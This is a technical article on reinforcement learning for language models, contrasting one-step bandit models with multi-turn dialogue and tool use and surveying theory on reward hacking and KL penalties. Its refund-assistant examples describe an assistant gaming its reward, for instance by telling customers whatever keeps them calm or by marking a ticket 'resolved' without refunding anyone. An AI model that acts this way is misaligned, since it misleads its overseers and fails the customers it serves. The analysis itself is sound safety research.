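# Where the Single-Step Bandit Model of Language Model Training Breaks: Multi-Turn Dialogue and Tool Use

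## How single-response and multi-turn training are modelled

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. It suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer word by word but a person or program can judge a finished answer, for example by choosing the better of two replies or by running tests on code. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date its first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

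The score used in training rarely captures everything the designers want, and a model under strong pressure to raise it may find ways to score well that the designers would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. Much of the theory about when reward hacking can happen and what limits it assumes that the model answers a prompt once, receives a score, and then gets an unrelated prompt. Chat assistants and coding agents instead act over several turns, responding each time to what a user or tool returns.

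### One prompt, one reply

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's automated support assistant that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In the simplest form of training, the assistant writes one reply, a grader scores it, and the episode ends.

This is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem: chance draws a context from a fixed distribution, the agent takes one action, and one reward follows. (The name comes from slot machines, and writers on the subject often call an action an "arm".) Write $x$ for the prompt, $\rho(x)$ for the distribution of prompts, $y$ for the whole reply and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each reply to each prompt. For a language model, the policy is simply the model. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

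$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \rho(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

In a bandit problem, as Murphy (2025) defines it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the next context depends on neither the previous context nor the action. In online advertising, one of his examples, the page a visitor is reading affects which advertisement will earn a click, but in this model the choice of advertisement does not affect which page comes next.

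### The same reply, token by token

A language model produces its reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. Describing this requires a Markov decision process (MDP), a many-step problem in which each action affects both the reward and the distribution of the next state. In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition only appends that token to the text, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write it as concatenation in *From r to Q*. All the randomness therefore comes from the policy, as Yang and colleagues point out. The reward is typically zero until the last token.

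Under those conditions the token-level MDP and the bandit are the same problem. Because appending is deterministic, the prompt and the tokens between them fix every state along the way. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so any rule for choosing tokens is also a rule for choosing whole replies, and any distribution over replies can be split back into token choices. If the only reward is $r(x,y)$, paid at the end, the expected reward comes out as the same number either way. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, put it in terms of arms: writing the tokens only builds the arm that the model then pulls.

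Samineni and colleagues also make a stronger claim about group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method that samples several answers to one question and favours those that score above the group's average. They argue that GRPO amounts to little more than supervised training on the model's own answers, weighted by whether a checker accepted them. On school mathematics problems and an arithmetic puzzle, this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO. But their argument also assumes right-or-wrong rewards and credit spread evenly over the tokens, and the equivalence of the two models requires neither assumption.

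*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) treats rewards for individual tokens as the main difference between the two formulations. Token rewards matter for learning because a trainer can see which part of a reply earned the score. They do not change which replies are best, because with deterministic appending they can be summed into a single reward $r(x,y)$ for the whole reply. Standard practice mixes the two formulations. Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers fit the reward as if for a bandit, then run an optimiser that estimates values token by token.

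### When somebody answers back

Now let the assistant talk to the customer. It asks for the order number; the customer sends it, or complains about having to look for it; the assistant queries the order system, and so on. A turn is one complete model output, either a message or a tool call, together with the reply of the user, tool or environment. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, take the whole history as the state. In that spirit, with $a_t$ for the model's output at turn $t$ and $o_{t+1}$ for the reply,

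$$o_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=(s_t,\,a_t,\,o_{t+1}).$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of turns over which reward counts, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) shows that the multi-turn model includes the simpler ones as special cases. It is a contextual bandit when $H=1$, and the token-level MDP when each action is a single token and the environment adds nothing.

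| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP | Multi-turn MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | Prompt plus tokens so far | History of outputs and replies |
| Action | A whole reply | One token | One whole message or tool call |
| Transition | None; the episode ends | Append the token | Append the output and a sampled reply |
| Reward | One score for the reply | Usually zero until the last token | Often zero until the interaction ends |
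| Horizon | One turn | One turn of many tokens | $H$ turns |

A multi-turn conversation cannot be treated as a single bandit action, because the user's replies are sampled along the way and the assistant does not write them. The nearest equivalent to a single action would be a complete plan, with a response ready for everything the user might say, and nobody trains on such plans. Jiang and colleagues also note that the model can no longer produce a trajectory by itself, so somebody has to supply real users or build a simulated one.

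There is usually also a hidden state behind the visible text, such as an order database, a file system or the customer's mood. When the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a setting close to the refund case, in which an agent handles returns and exchanges for a shop. The agent cannot see the shop's database directly, but reads and writes it through tools, which are deterministic Python functions. Another language model plays the customer, using private instructions (one customer is "in debt and sad today"), and its replies are random samples. Each message from the agent joins the history from which the customer's next reply is generated, and so changes the customer's state.

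*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws a common distinction between an agent's text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and its structured actions, which can query or alter the environment. This is reasonable for an agent that reasons in text before running a command, but it does not fit an agent talking to a customer, who reads the text and reacts. In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (2025), the simulated customer also has tools, and checks a mock phone's status bar or toggles mobile data when the agent asks.

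We can handle hidden state without another model by treating the history as the state and letting $P$ average over whatever the agent cannot see. Murphy makes the general point that enlarging the state to include the past restores the Markov property. But the hidden state still persists, so a wrong database entry is still there five turns later. If an annoyed customer comes back next week still annoyed, even an assistant that trains on single replies no longer faces a fixed distribution of prompts.

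### Returns, values and visit counts

The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. Many authors multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, so that later rewards count for less. For language models, whose episodes are finite, $\gamma=1$ is common. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and the Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. In a bandit, the episode ends after one action, so $Q$ is the reward for that action.

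A further quantity matters a good deal for reward hacking. The occupancy measure counts how often, in expectation, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

The expected return is the sum over turns of the expected reward at each turn. Writing out those expectations and collecting the terms that belong to the same state and action gives

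$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

So the return is the sum of reward times occupancy. With a discount, $d_\pi$ includes the factor $\gamma^t$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under every reward function of this form.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the kettle conversation lasts two turns. At the first turn, the assistant either asks for the order number or quotes the returns rules. The customer stays calm with probability 0.9 if it asks and 0.5 if it quotes the rules. At the second turn, the assistant refunds a calm customer, for a reward of 1, or apologises to an angry one, for a reward of 0.2. The first turn earns no reward. Asking then has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and quoting the rules has a Q-value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. An assistant that does each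 half the time has a value of 0.76. Visit counts give the same value, because this assistant refunds a calm customer 0.7 times per conversation on average and apologises to an angry one 0.3 times, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

If the assistant always asks for the order number, the count for calm customers rises from 0.7 to 0.9, although its behaviour towards calm customers has not changed. This cannot happen in the bandit, where the occupancy measure is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$ and training can change only $\pi(y\mid x)$.

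### The reward in training, and the penalty for drifting

Training optimises the proxy reward, $\tilde r$, while the true reward, $r$, expresses what the designers want. For example, the shop might train on star ratings when it wants customers to get the refunds they are due and no others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal in such training "at best a proxy objective". Exact, automatic checks can also be proxies. In τ-bench, the reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could earn this reward after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's rules forbid. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected return of one and lowers that of the other.

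The usual restraint is to keep the trained model close to where it started. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty charges for departing from it. For a single reply to prompt $x$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[x],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[x]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

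The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained model assigns more probability to replies that were unlikely before training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

Over several turns, the trained and reference policies can be compared by the divergence between their distributions over whole trajectories. Lang and colleagues prove that this divergence equals the expected sum of the per-turn divergences at the states the trained policy visits. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's replies. Because the same customer answers both policies, the customer's factors cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. The penalty therefore penalises changes in what the model writes, with no separate term for how the customer responds.

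### Four properties of the one-step model

In the bandit version of the refund case, contexts do not depend on the policy. Complaints arrive from a fixed stream, and a curt reply to one customer does not change the next prompt. In a multi-turn conversation, the customer's second message depends partly on the assistant's first reply. An assistant that scores higher with calm customers can therefore raise its score either by solving problems well or by telling people whatever keeps them calm until the conversation is rated.

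In single-response training, the model's own sampling is the only source of randomness once the prompt is given. In the conversation, the user may answer the same request for an order number with the number or with insults, so two runs with identical assistant messages can end with different scores. Not all multi-turn tasks have this randomness. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) models its long agent tasks with deterministic transitions and one outcome reward after the last turn. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) covers a class of problems in which the starting state is random and every later step is deterministic, though possibly unknown to the learner. In such a task, the starting state and the sequence of actions determine everything that follows, so the sequence could in principle count as a single arm. The learner still has to find out where each sequence leads, and *A Survey of Reinforcement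 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says the main appeal of the bandit view is that it avoids that kind of exploration.

Reward is also immediate, because the grader scores the reply that the assistant has just written. When the score comes only after the ticket closes, some procedure has to work out which of ten messages to credit for it. Asking raters to judge each turn does not easily solve this problem. Lang and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks for more details when the user wanted an answer. A rater who sees only that turn cannot tell whether the question was a good move, because that depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it.

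Finally, the bandit model assumes that the agent cannot alter the evaluator, because $r(x,y)$ is a fixed function. A reply can fool the grader, for instance by claiming that the refund has gone through, but it cannot change how the grader works or what records it consults. If the assistant can write to the ticket system and the shop computes its score from a field marked "resolved", the assistant can set that field without refunding anybody. In τ-bench, the agent can write to the shop's database but cannot see the correct outcome against which the benchmark compares it. Whether the agent can tamper with the evaluator depends more on its access than on the number of turns. A single reply consisting of code could tamper with a poorly secured grader that runs it, and the bandit model rules this out only by assumption.

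## When a proxy reward can be hacked: one step compared with many

Suppose the online shop trains its assistant on star ratings, and wants to know beforehand whether a higher rating could ever come with worse service. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this question into a definition. A true reward $r$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ are a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

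$$J_r(\pi)>J_r(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\tilde r}(\pi)<J_{\tilde r}(\pi').$$

If the set contains no such policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. The definition does not depend on whether training would ever move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, because Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume anything about the optimiser's path.

A proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The more interesting question is whether a proxy can be simpler than the true reward and still be unhackable.

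One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Two plans that tie under one reward may not tie under the other, but the two rewards never rank plans in opposite orders. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

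The first proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. The random case is the relevant one for language models because they normally sample their replies.

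### Why most proxies fail, with or without later turns

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this failure. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes every small adjustment to the action probabilities of some policy, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it must be equivalent. The set of all policies meets this condition. So a proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward, even if it only scores as equal two policies that the true reward does not, is either trivial or hackable.

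The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The return is linear in those coordinates, so the policies with the same true return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through its point, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. The proxy has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces tilt differently, a wedge between them contains points where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. When the available policies fill a region around the point, some of them lie in the wedge, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

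The two rewards in an unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface and increase toward the same side of it. This settles comparisons only inside the region. For two policies elsewhere that tie under the true reward, the proof picks a policy inside the region and shrinks their differences from it by the same factor until both points lie in the region. Linearity preserves the tie, and the shared surface makes it a tie under the proxy too. Scaling back up shows that the original policies also tie under the proxy.

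The hard part is showing that the available policies fill a region of visit counts. This is easy in a bandit, because the visit counts are just $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, a rescaled copy of the policy. Over many steps the relation is less direct. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway, which behaves quite differently if it tosses one coin to choose between always going left and always going right than if it tosses a coin at every step. They show that if a policy gives every action some probability, its visit counts determine it, since dividing the count for an action by the total visits to the state gives the action's probability. By a theorem from topology, an open set of policies then gives an open set of visit counts.

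The argument requires that there be finitely many states and actions and that every state be reachable, but it assumes nothing else about transitions. It holds when the episode ends after one reply, when the environment only appends tokens, and when a customer answers unpredictably for twenty turns. The negative result therefore applies to both single-response and multi-turn training.

Considering only well-trained policies does not rule out hacking either. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The same reasoning applies to the policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every action some probability. A KL penalty can limit the damage from hacking, but it cannot make a hackable pair of reward functions unhackable.

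### Finite sets of policies

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, under a mild condition, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. To find one, they gradually rotate the true reward until it points in the opposite direction. This eventually reverses every preference between policies, and each preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. They stop at the first tie, where the new reward no longer distinguishes at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but has not reversed any preference.

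The original condition was that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a non-trivial reward must prefer one of them, so two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite orders.

A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model has a finite set, so a safe simplified proxy normally exists. The theorem does not help the developer find it, because the construction starts from the true reward. Deterministic policies also form a finite set, and the transitions between states affect which rankings of them are possible. Skalse and colleagues work through a case with two states and two actions, in which the action determines the next state. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 strict rankings of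 the four deterministic policies. If the two states were instead prompts chosen by coin toss, reward functions could produce only 8, because improving the reply to one prompt would add the same amount to the expected reward however the policy replied to the other.

Neither theorem clearly covers neural networks. A network can represent infinitely many policies, but it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and replies, so those policies form a thin surface in the space of all policies and contain no open set. For infinite sets of this sort, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable simplification and one that does not. It would be optimistic to expect a network to allow one, because nobody chooses a network's architecture so that its set of policies suits a particular true reward.

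### An offset that matters only when there is a next turn

Theorem 1 leaves equivalent rewards as the safe case, and whether two rewards are equivalent does depend on transitions. The clearest example is a context-only offset, an amount $b(x)$ that the proxy adds to every reply to prompt $x$, good or bad. In a bandit, it changes the return of a policy by

$$\sum_x\rho(x)\,b(x),$$

which is the same for all policies because training cannot change $\rho$. The ranking of policies stays as it was, however large the offset. In a many-step problem, the offset contributes

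$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,b(s),\qquad d_\pi(s)=\sum_a d_\pi(s,a),$$

and this sum depends on the policy, because the policy affects which states the agent reaches. The offset has become a reward for steering the conversation towards some states and away from others.

Reward models trained in the usual way contain offsets of this kind. A developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt and fits a reward so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

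$$\sigma\big(\tilde r(x,y_1)-\tilde r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gap between the two rewards matters. Any term $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction, so the preference data don't determine it. Its value depends on incidental details of the fitting procedure, which is harmless for single replies.

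Now suppose the assistant can close the customer's ticket or continue the conversation. "Close" earns 1 under both rewards and ends the episode. "Continue" earns 0 under both, and with probability $q$ the customer sends a follow-up message; otherwise the episode ends. The follow-up state is worth 0.5 under the true reward and 3 under the proxy, whatever the assistant writes there. The proxy is therefore correct except in this one state, where it is 2.5 too high.

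First treat the two states as separate prompts, as a developer does when training on single turns taken from old conversations. If a fixed fraction $f$ of the prompts are follow-ups and the assistant closes with probability $p$, the returns are

$$J_r=(1-f)\,p+0.5f,\qquad J_{\tilde r}=(1-f)\,p+3f.$$

They differ by $2.5f$, which the assistant cannot influence. Both rewards favour closing more often, and they agree on every comparison.

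With transitions, the follow-up arrives only if the assistant continues:

$$J_r=p+(1-p)\,0.5q,\qquad J_{\tilde r}=p+(1-p)\,3q.$$

The true return still rises with $p$, since $0.5q$ is always below 1. The proxy return rises with $p$ only when $3q<1$, so the pair is hackable exactly when $q$ exceeds 1/3. At $q=1/3$ the proxy return doesn't depend on $p$, so the proxy is trivial. If half of customers write back ($q=1/2$), always continuing raises the assistant's proxy return from 1 to 1.5 but lowers its true return from 1 to 0.25.

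The pair of rewards is hackable because the next state depends on the assistant's action. It is still hackable when the customer always writes back, so the replies need not be random, and two turns are enough. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the condition becomes $\gamma q>1/3$, so an assistant with a small enough $\gamma$ would close the ticket.

Some training methods remove the offset in the one-step case but not over several steps. GRPO, for example, compares the reward for each answer to a prompt with the average reward across several answers, which cancels any offset they all share. If it instead compares whole conversations that start from the same prompt, the offset remains because only some of them reach the follow-up state.

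Collecting different preference data can help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both answers to come from the same prompt, and argues that comparisons across prompts can improve the quality of the annotations. Such comparisons would also tie the offsets of different prompts to one another. But a single constant, the same for all prompts, would remain free, and even that can matter. Suppose the reward model adds 2.5 to the true reward at every turn. Closing then earns 3.5 and continuing earns $2.5+3q$, so the assistant prefers to continue when $q$ exceeds 1/3, exactly as before. A constant bonus per turn is harmless only if all conversations have the same number of turns. Comparing whole conversations with the same opening message is safer, because whatever cancels then depends only on the opening. (Potential-based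 shaping, which a later section covers, changes rewards along the way without changing any ranking.)

The example also shows why the user simulator's accuracy matters. If real customers write back 20% of the time, the proxy is safe, but training with a simulated customer who writes back half the time would teach the assistant to continue. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this kind of error, where the reward stays fixed and the transition probabilities are wrong. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, and proves that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable unless the models are equivalent or one is trivial. Finite sets offer less protection than they do for rewards, because an interesting unexploitable pair may not exist even with the extra conditions. The problem disappears when the discount factor is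 zero, because a policy's value then doesn't depend on transitions. Training on single replies likewise requires no model of how customers respond.

### Is the definition too strict?

A single reversed comparison makes a pair of true and proxy rewards hackable, however small the reversal and however unlikely it is to arise in training. The refund example shows that fully maximising the proxy in a hackable pair can still give the best true return. Set $q=0.1$, and let the assistant choose between a good and a poor reply to the follow-up. The good reply has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 3, while the poor reply has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2.5. One assistant closes the ticket 53% of the time and otherwise gives the poor reply to any follow-up. Another closes it 50% of the time and otherwise gives the good reply. The second assistant has a higher proxy return than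 the first (0.65 against 0.6475) but a lower true return (0.525 against 0.53), so the pair of rewards is hackable. An assistant that fully maximises this proxy always closes the ticket, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of hackability, even if no optimiser would ever find it. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They defend the strict version as a starting point for theory, and suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some $\varepsilon$ or weighting reversals by how likely they are to arise in training. They also note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

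That seems the right way to read the result. Knowing that a pair is unhackable would strongly reassure designers, but Theorem 1 shows that they can almost never have that assurance. They learn much less from finding that a pair is hackable, because nearly every pair is.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, raise a broader difficulty with theory that measures performance against the optimum, because a policy can be suboptimal and still do good. They propose comparing a policy with the baseline of deploying no agent. If a customer without an assistant gets 0, even the assistant that always continues is an improvement, because its true return is $0.5q$. Hackability depends only on how policies are ranked, so it cannot distinguish this suboptimal but useful assistant from a harmful one.

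### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ask how often optimising a proxy lowers the true reward, and when to stop. They look for cases where the true return first rises with optimisation and then falls.

In one study, researchers generated small artificial environments, including grids, random transition tables and branching trees, and drew two random reward functions for each. They treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other in increasing proportions to make ten proxies, from close to distant. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true return, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Optimising a wrong proxy therefore often did not cause this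 decline, although rewards drawn at random may not resemble the mistakes that designers make.

Their explanation uses the same visit-count space as Theorem 1. The visit counts of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. An optimiser starting inside it moves straight along the proxy reward's direction, and if that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face and has to move along it. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, as it may be, the true return begins to fall.

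This gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\tilde r}(\pi_i)}{\lVert d_{\pi_{i+1}}-d_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M\tilde r\rVert .$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved in visit counts. On the right, $M$ keeps only the part of the reward that lies along directions in which visit counts can change, so $\lVert M\tilde r\rVert$ is the fastest possible gain. With $\theta=30°$, training stops when the rate of gain drops below half its maximum. Below that rate, the step points more than 60° away from the proxy and would lower the return under some reward within 30° of the proxy. If the rate of gain only declines during training, stopping at this point gives the policy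 with the best worst-case true return among those the optimiser passes through.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time. But stopping early lost some of the true reward, from an average of 10% in environments with random transition tables to 44% in the grid with a cliff. This happened because the rule has to prevent a fall for every reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

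The theorem holds for one step and for many, but it is harder to apply over many. In a bandit, the set of prompts is fixed, so visit counts change only when the model's reply probabilities change. In a conversation, the developer has to estimate how often each policy reaches each state, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimates from sampled trajectories may be noisy and take a lot of computation. The angle also depends on transitions, through $M$. In the first version of the refund example, which has one choice, the angle between the two rewards is 0° when contexts are fixed. With transitions, it is 0° for $q$ below 1/3 and 180° for $q$ above 1/3. A developer who measured the angle on single replies could therefore enter a bound that is badly wrong, and the guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds the bound.

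Karwowski and colleagues also varied features of the environment one at a time. The true return fell slightly more when the discount factor was higher, which gives later rewards more weight, but the correlation was only 0.07. They concluded that randomness in the transitions made no difference. These results are weak evidence that long horizons are to blame, and they come from random environments in which nobody had deliberately placed an exploitable reward several steps away.

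### Repairing the proxy

Designers can also try to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a human-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, collect trajectories from that policy and a reference policy, and ask which of two trajectories is better. They then fit the correction to the answers, mainly by lowering rewards that the proxy set too high, and repeat the process.

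Their guarantee applies once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next. The trained policy then does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward, and the repaired and true rewards are unhackable relative to a set containing only those two policies. They prove a matching result for a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is based on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy.

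Unhackability on two policies is a weak guarantee because it implies nothing about a third. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so that reward ranks it at least as high as the reference policy, and by the theorem the true reward does too. But by Theorem 1, the repaired reward is still hackable on the set of all policies unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

Even this requires strong assumptions. The person comparing trajectories must make no mistakes and must judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones. The data must pair every trajectory one policy can produce with every trajectory the other can produce. In a conversation, users can reply in an enormous number of ways, so no developer could collect that data.

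The method worked better in practice than the theory requires. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small gardening game, with episodes of 100 to 5,760 steps. They simulated noisy preferences from the known true reward. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat every alternative they tried with the same number of preferences. When they trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task it eventually deteriorated, as the optimiser reached policies that had not been compared with any others during the repair.

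## The KL penalty over long interactions

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against a faulty proxy reward, and with single replies it covers everything that training can change. Over twenty turns, however, slight changes to each message can add up to a conversation that the reference policy would almost never have. Whether the penalty still works as a safeguard depends on what it measures and how designers sum it across turns.

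### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a proxy reward that tracks their goal there. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because the two go together when people drive normally. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

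In their definition, a correlated proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is narrower than the definition of a hackable pair, which requires only one reversed comparison between any two policies. It also excludes rewards that were unrelated to the goal from the start.

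To state their main result, rescale the occupancy measure so that it sums to 1, call it $\mu_\pi$, and let $J$ be the average reward per step. Write $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\tilde r}$ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 is then

$$\frac{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r}\;\ge\;\frac1c\left(\frac{J_{\tilde r}(\pi)-J_{\tilde r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\tilde r}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

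$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The left side is the change in true return, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy return, in the same units. The second term is a penalty with two factors. The factor $1-c^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not account for. The other factor, the chi-squared divergence, is large when the policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes. The theorem requires that the policy never go where the reference policy never goes.

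To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then subtract $c$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance $1-c^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the visit counts can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the product of its variance and the chi-squared divergence between the old and new counts. Rearranging gives the bound.

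In the refund example from the previous section, half of customers write back if the assistant continues. If the reference policy closes 90% of tickets at once, and we count two turns per conversation with zero reward after it ends, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.79, even though the proxy rewards follow-ups too much. An assistant that always continues raises the proxy return by 0.36 standard deviations, but it visits states that are rare under the reference policy so often that $\chi^2$ is 6.6 and the penalty is 1.59. The bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the true return improves, and the true return in fact falls by 0.69 standard deviations.

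Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the proxy return minus the penalty. The reference policy has no gain and no penalty, so the best policy on this objective cannot have a lower true return than the reference policy, though it may not have a higher one. In the refund example, continuing more often adds more to the penalty than to the proxy return, and closing more often lowers the proxy return, so training would leave the assistant unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen even when some other policy would improve both returns.

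The largest gain the theorem can guarantee is $(1-\sqrt{1-c^2})/c$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is half of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when $c$ is 0.8 and about a quarter when $c$ is 0.5. This gain shrinks as the proxy gets worse because the larger penalty outweighs the increase in $1/c$. Designers also have to know $c$ to set the penalty, and they cannot calculate it without the true reward.

A well-fitted reward model is normally a correlated proxy, but it can still be very wrong in states the reference policy rarely visits. If the proxy is 10 points too high in a state that accounts for one in 10,000 visits, that error adds only 0.001 to its average error. A policy that learns to reach that state gets the extra 10 points on every visit.

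### Penalising actions or penalising visits

The KL penalty in ordinary language model training compares how two policies act in each state. Theorem 5.1 compares how often they visit each state and act in a given way there. In a contextual bandit, these are the same comparison. The visit counts are $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, the prompt distribution $\rho(x)$ cancels in the ratio of the two policies, and

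$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x\rho(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The same holds for chi-squared and other divergences built from that ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove it for KL in the token-level MDP, where appending a token is deterministic and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state.

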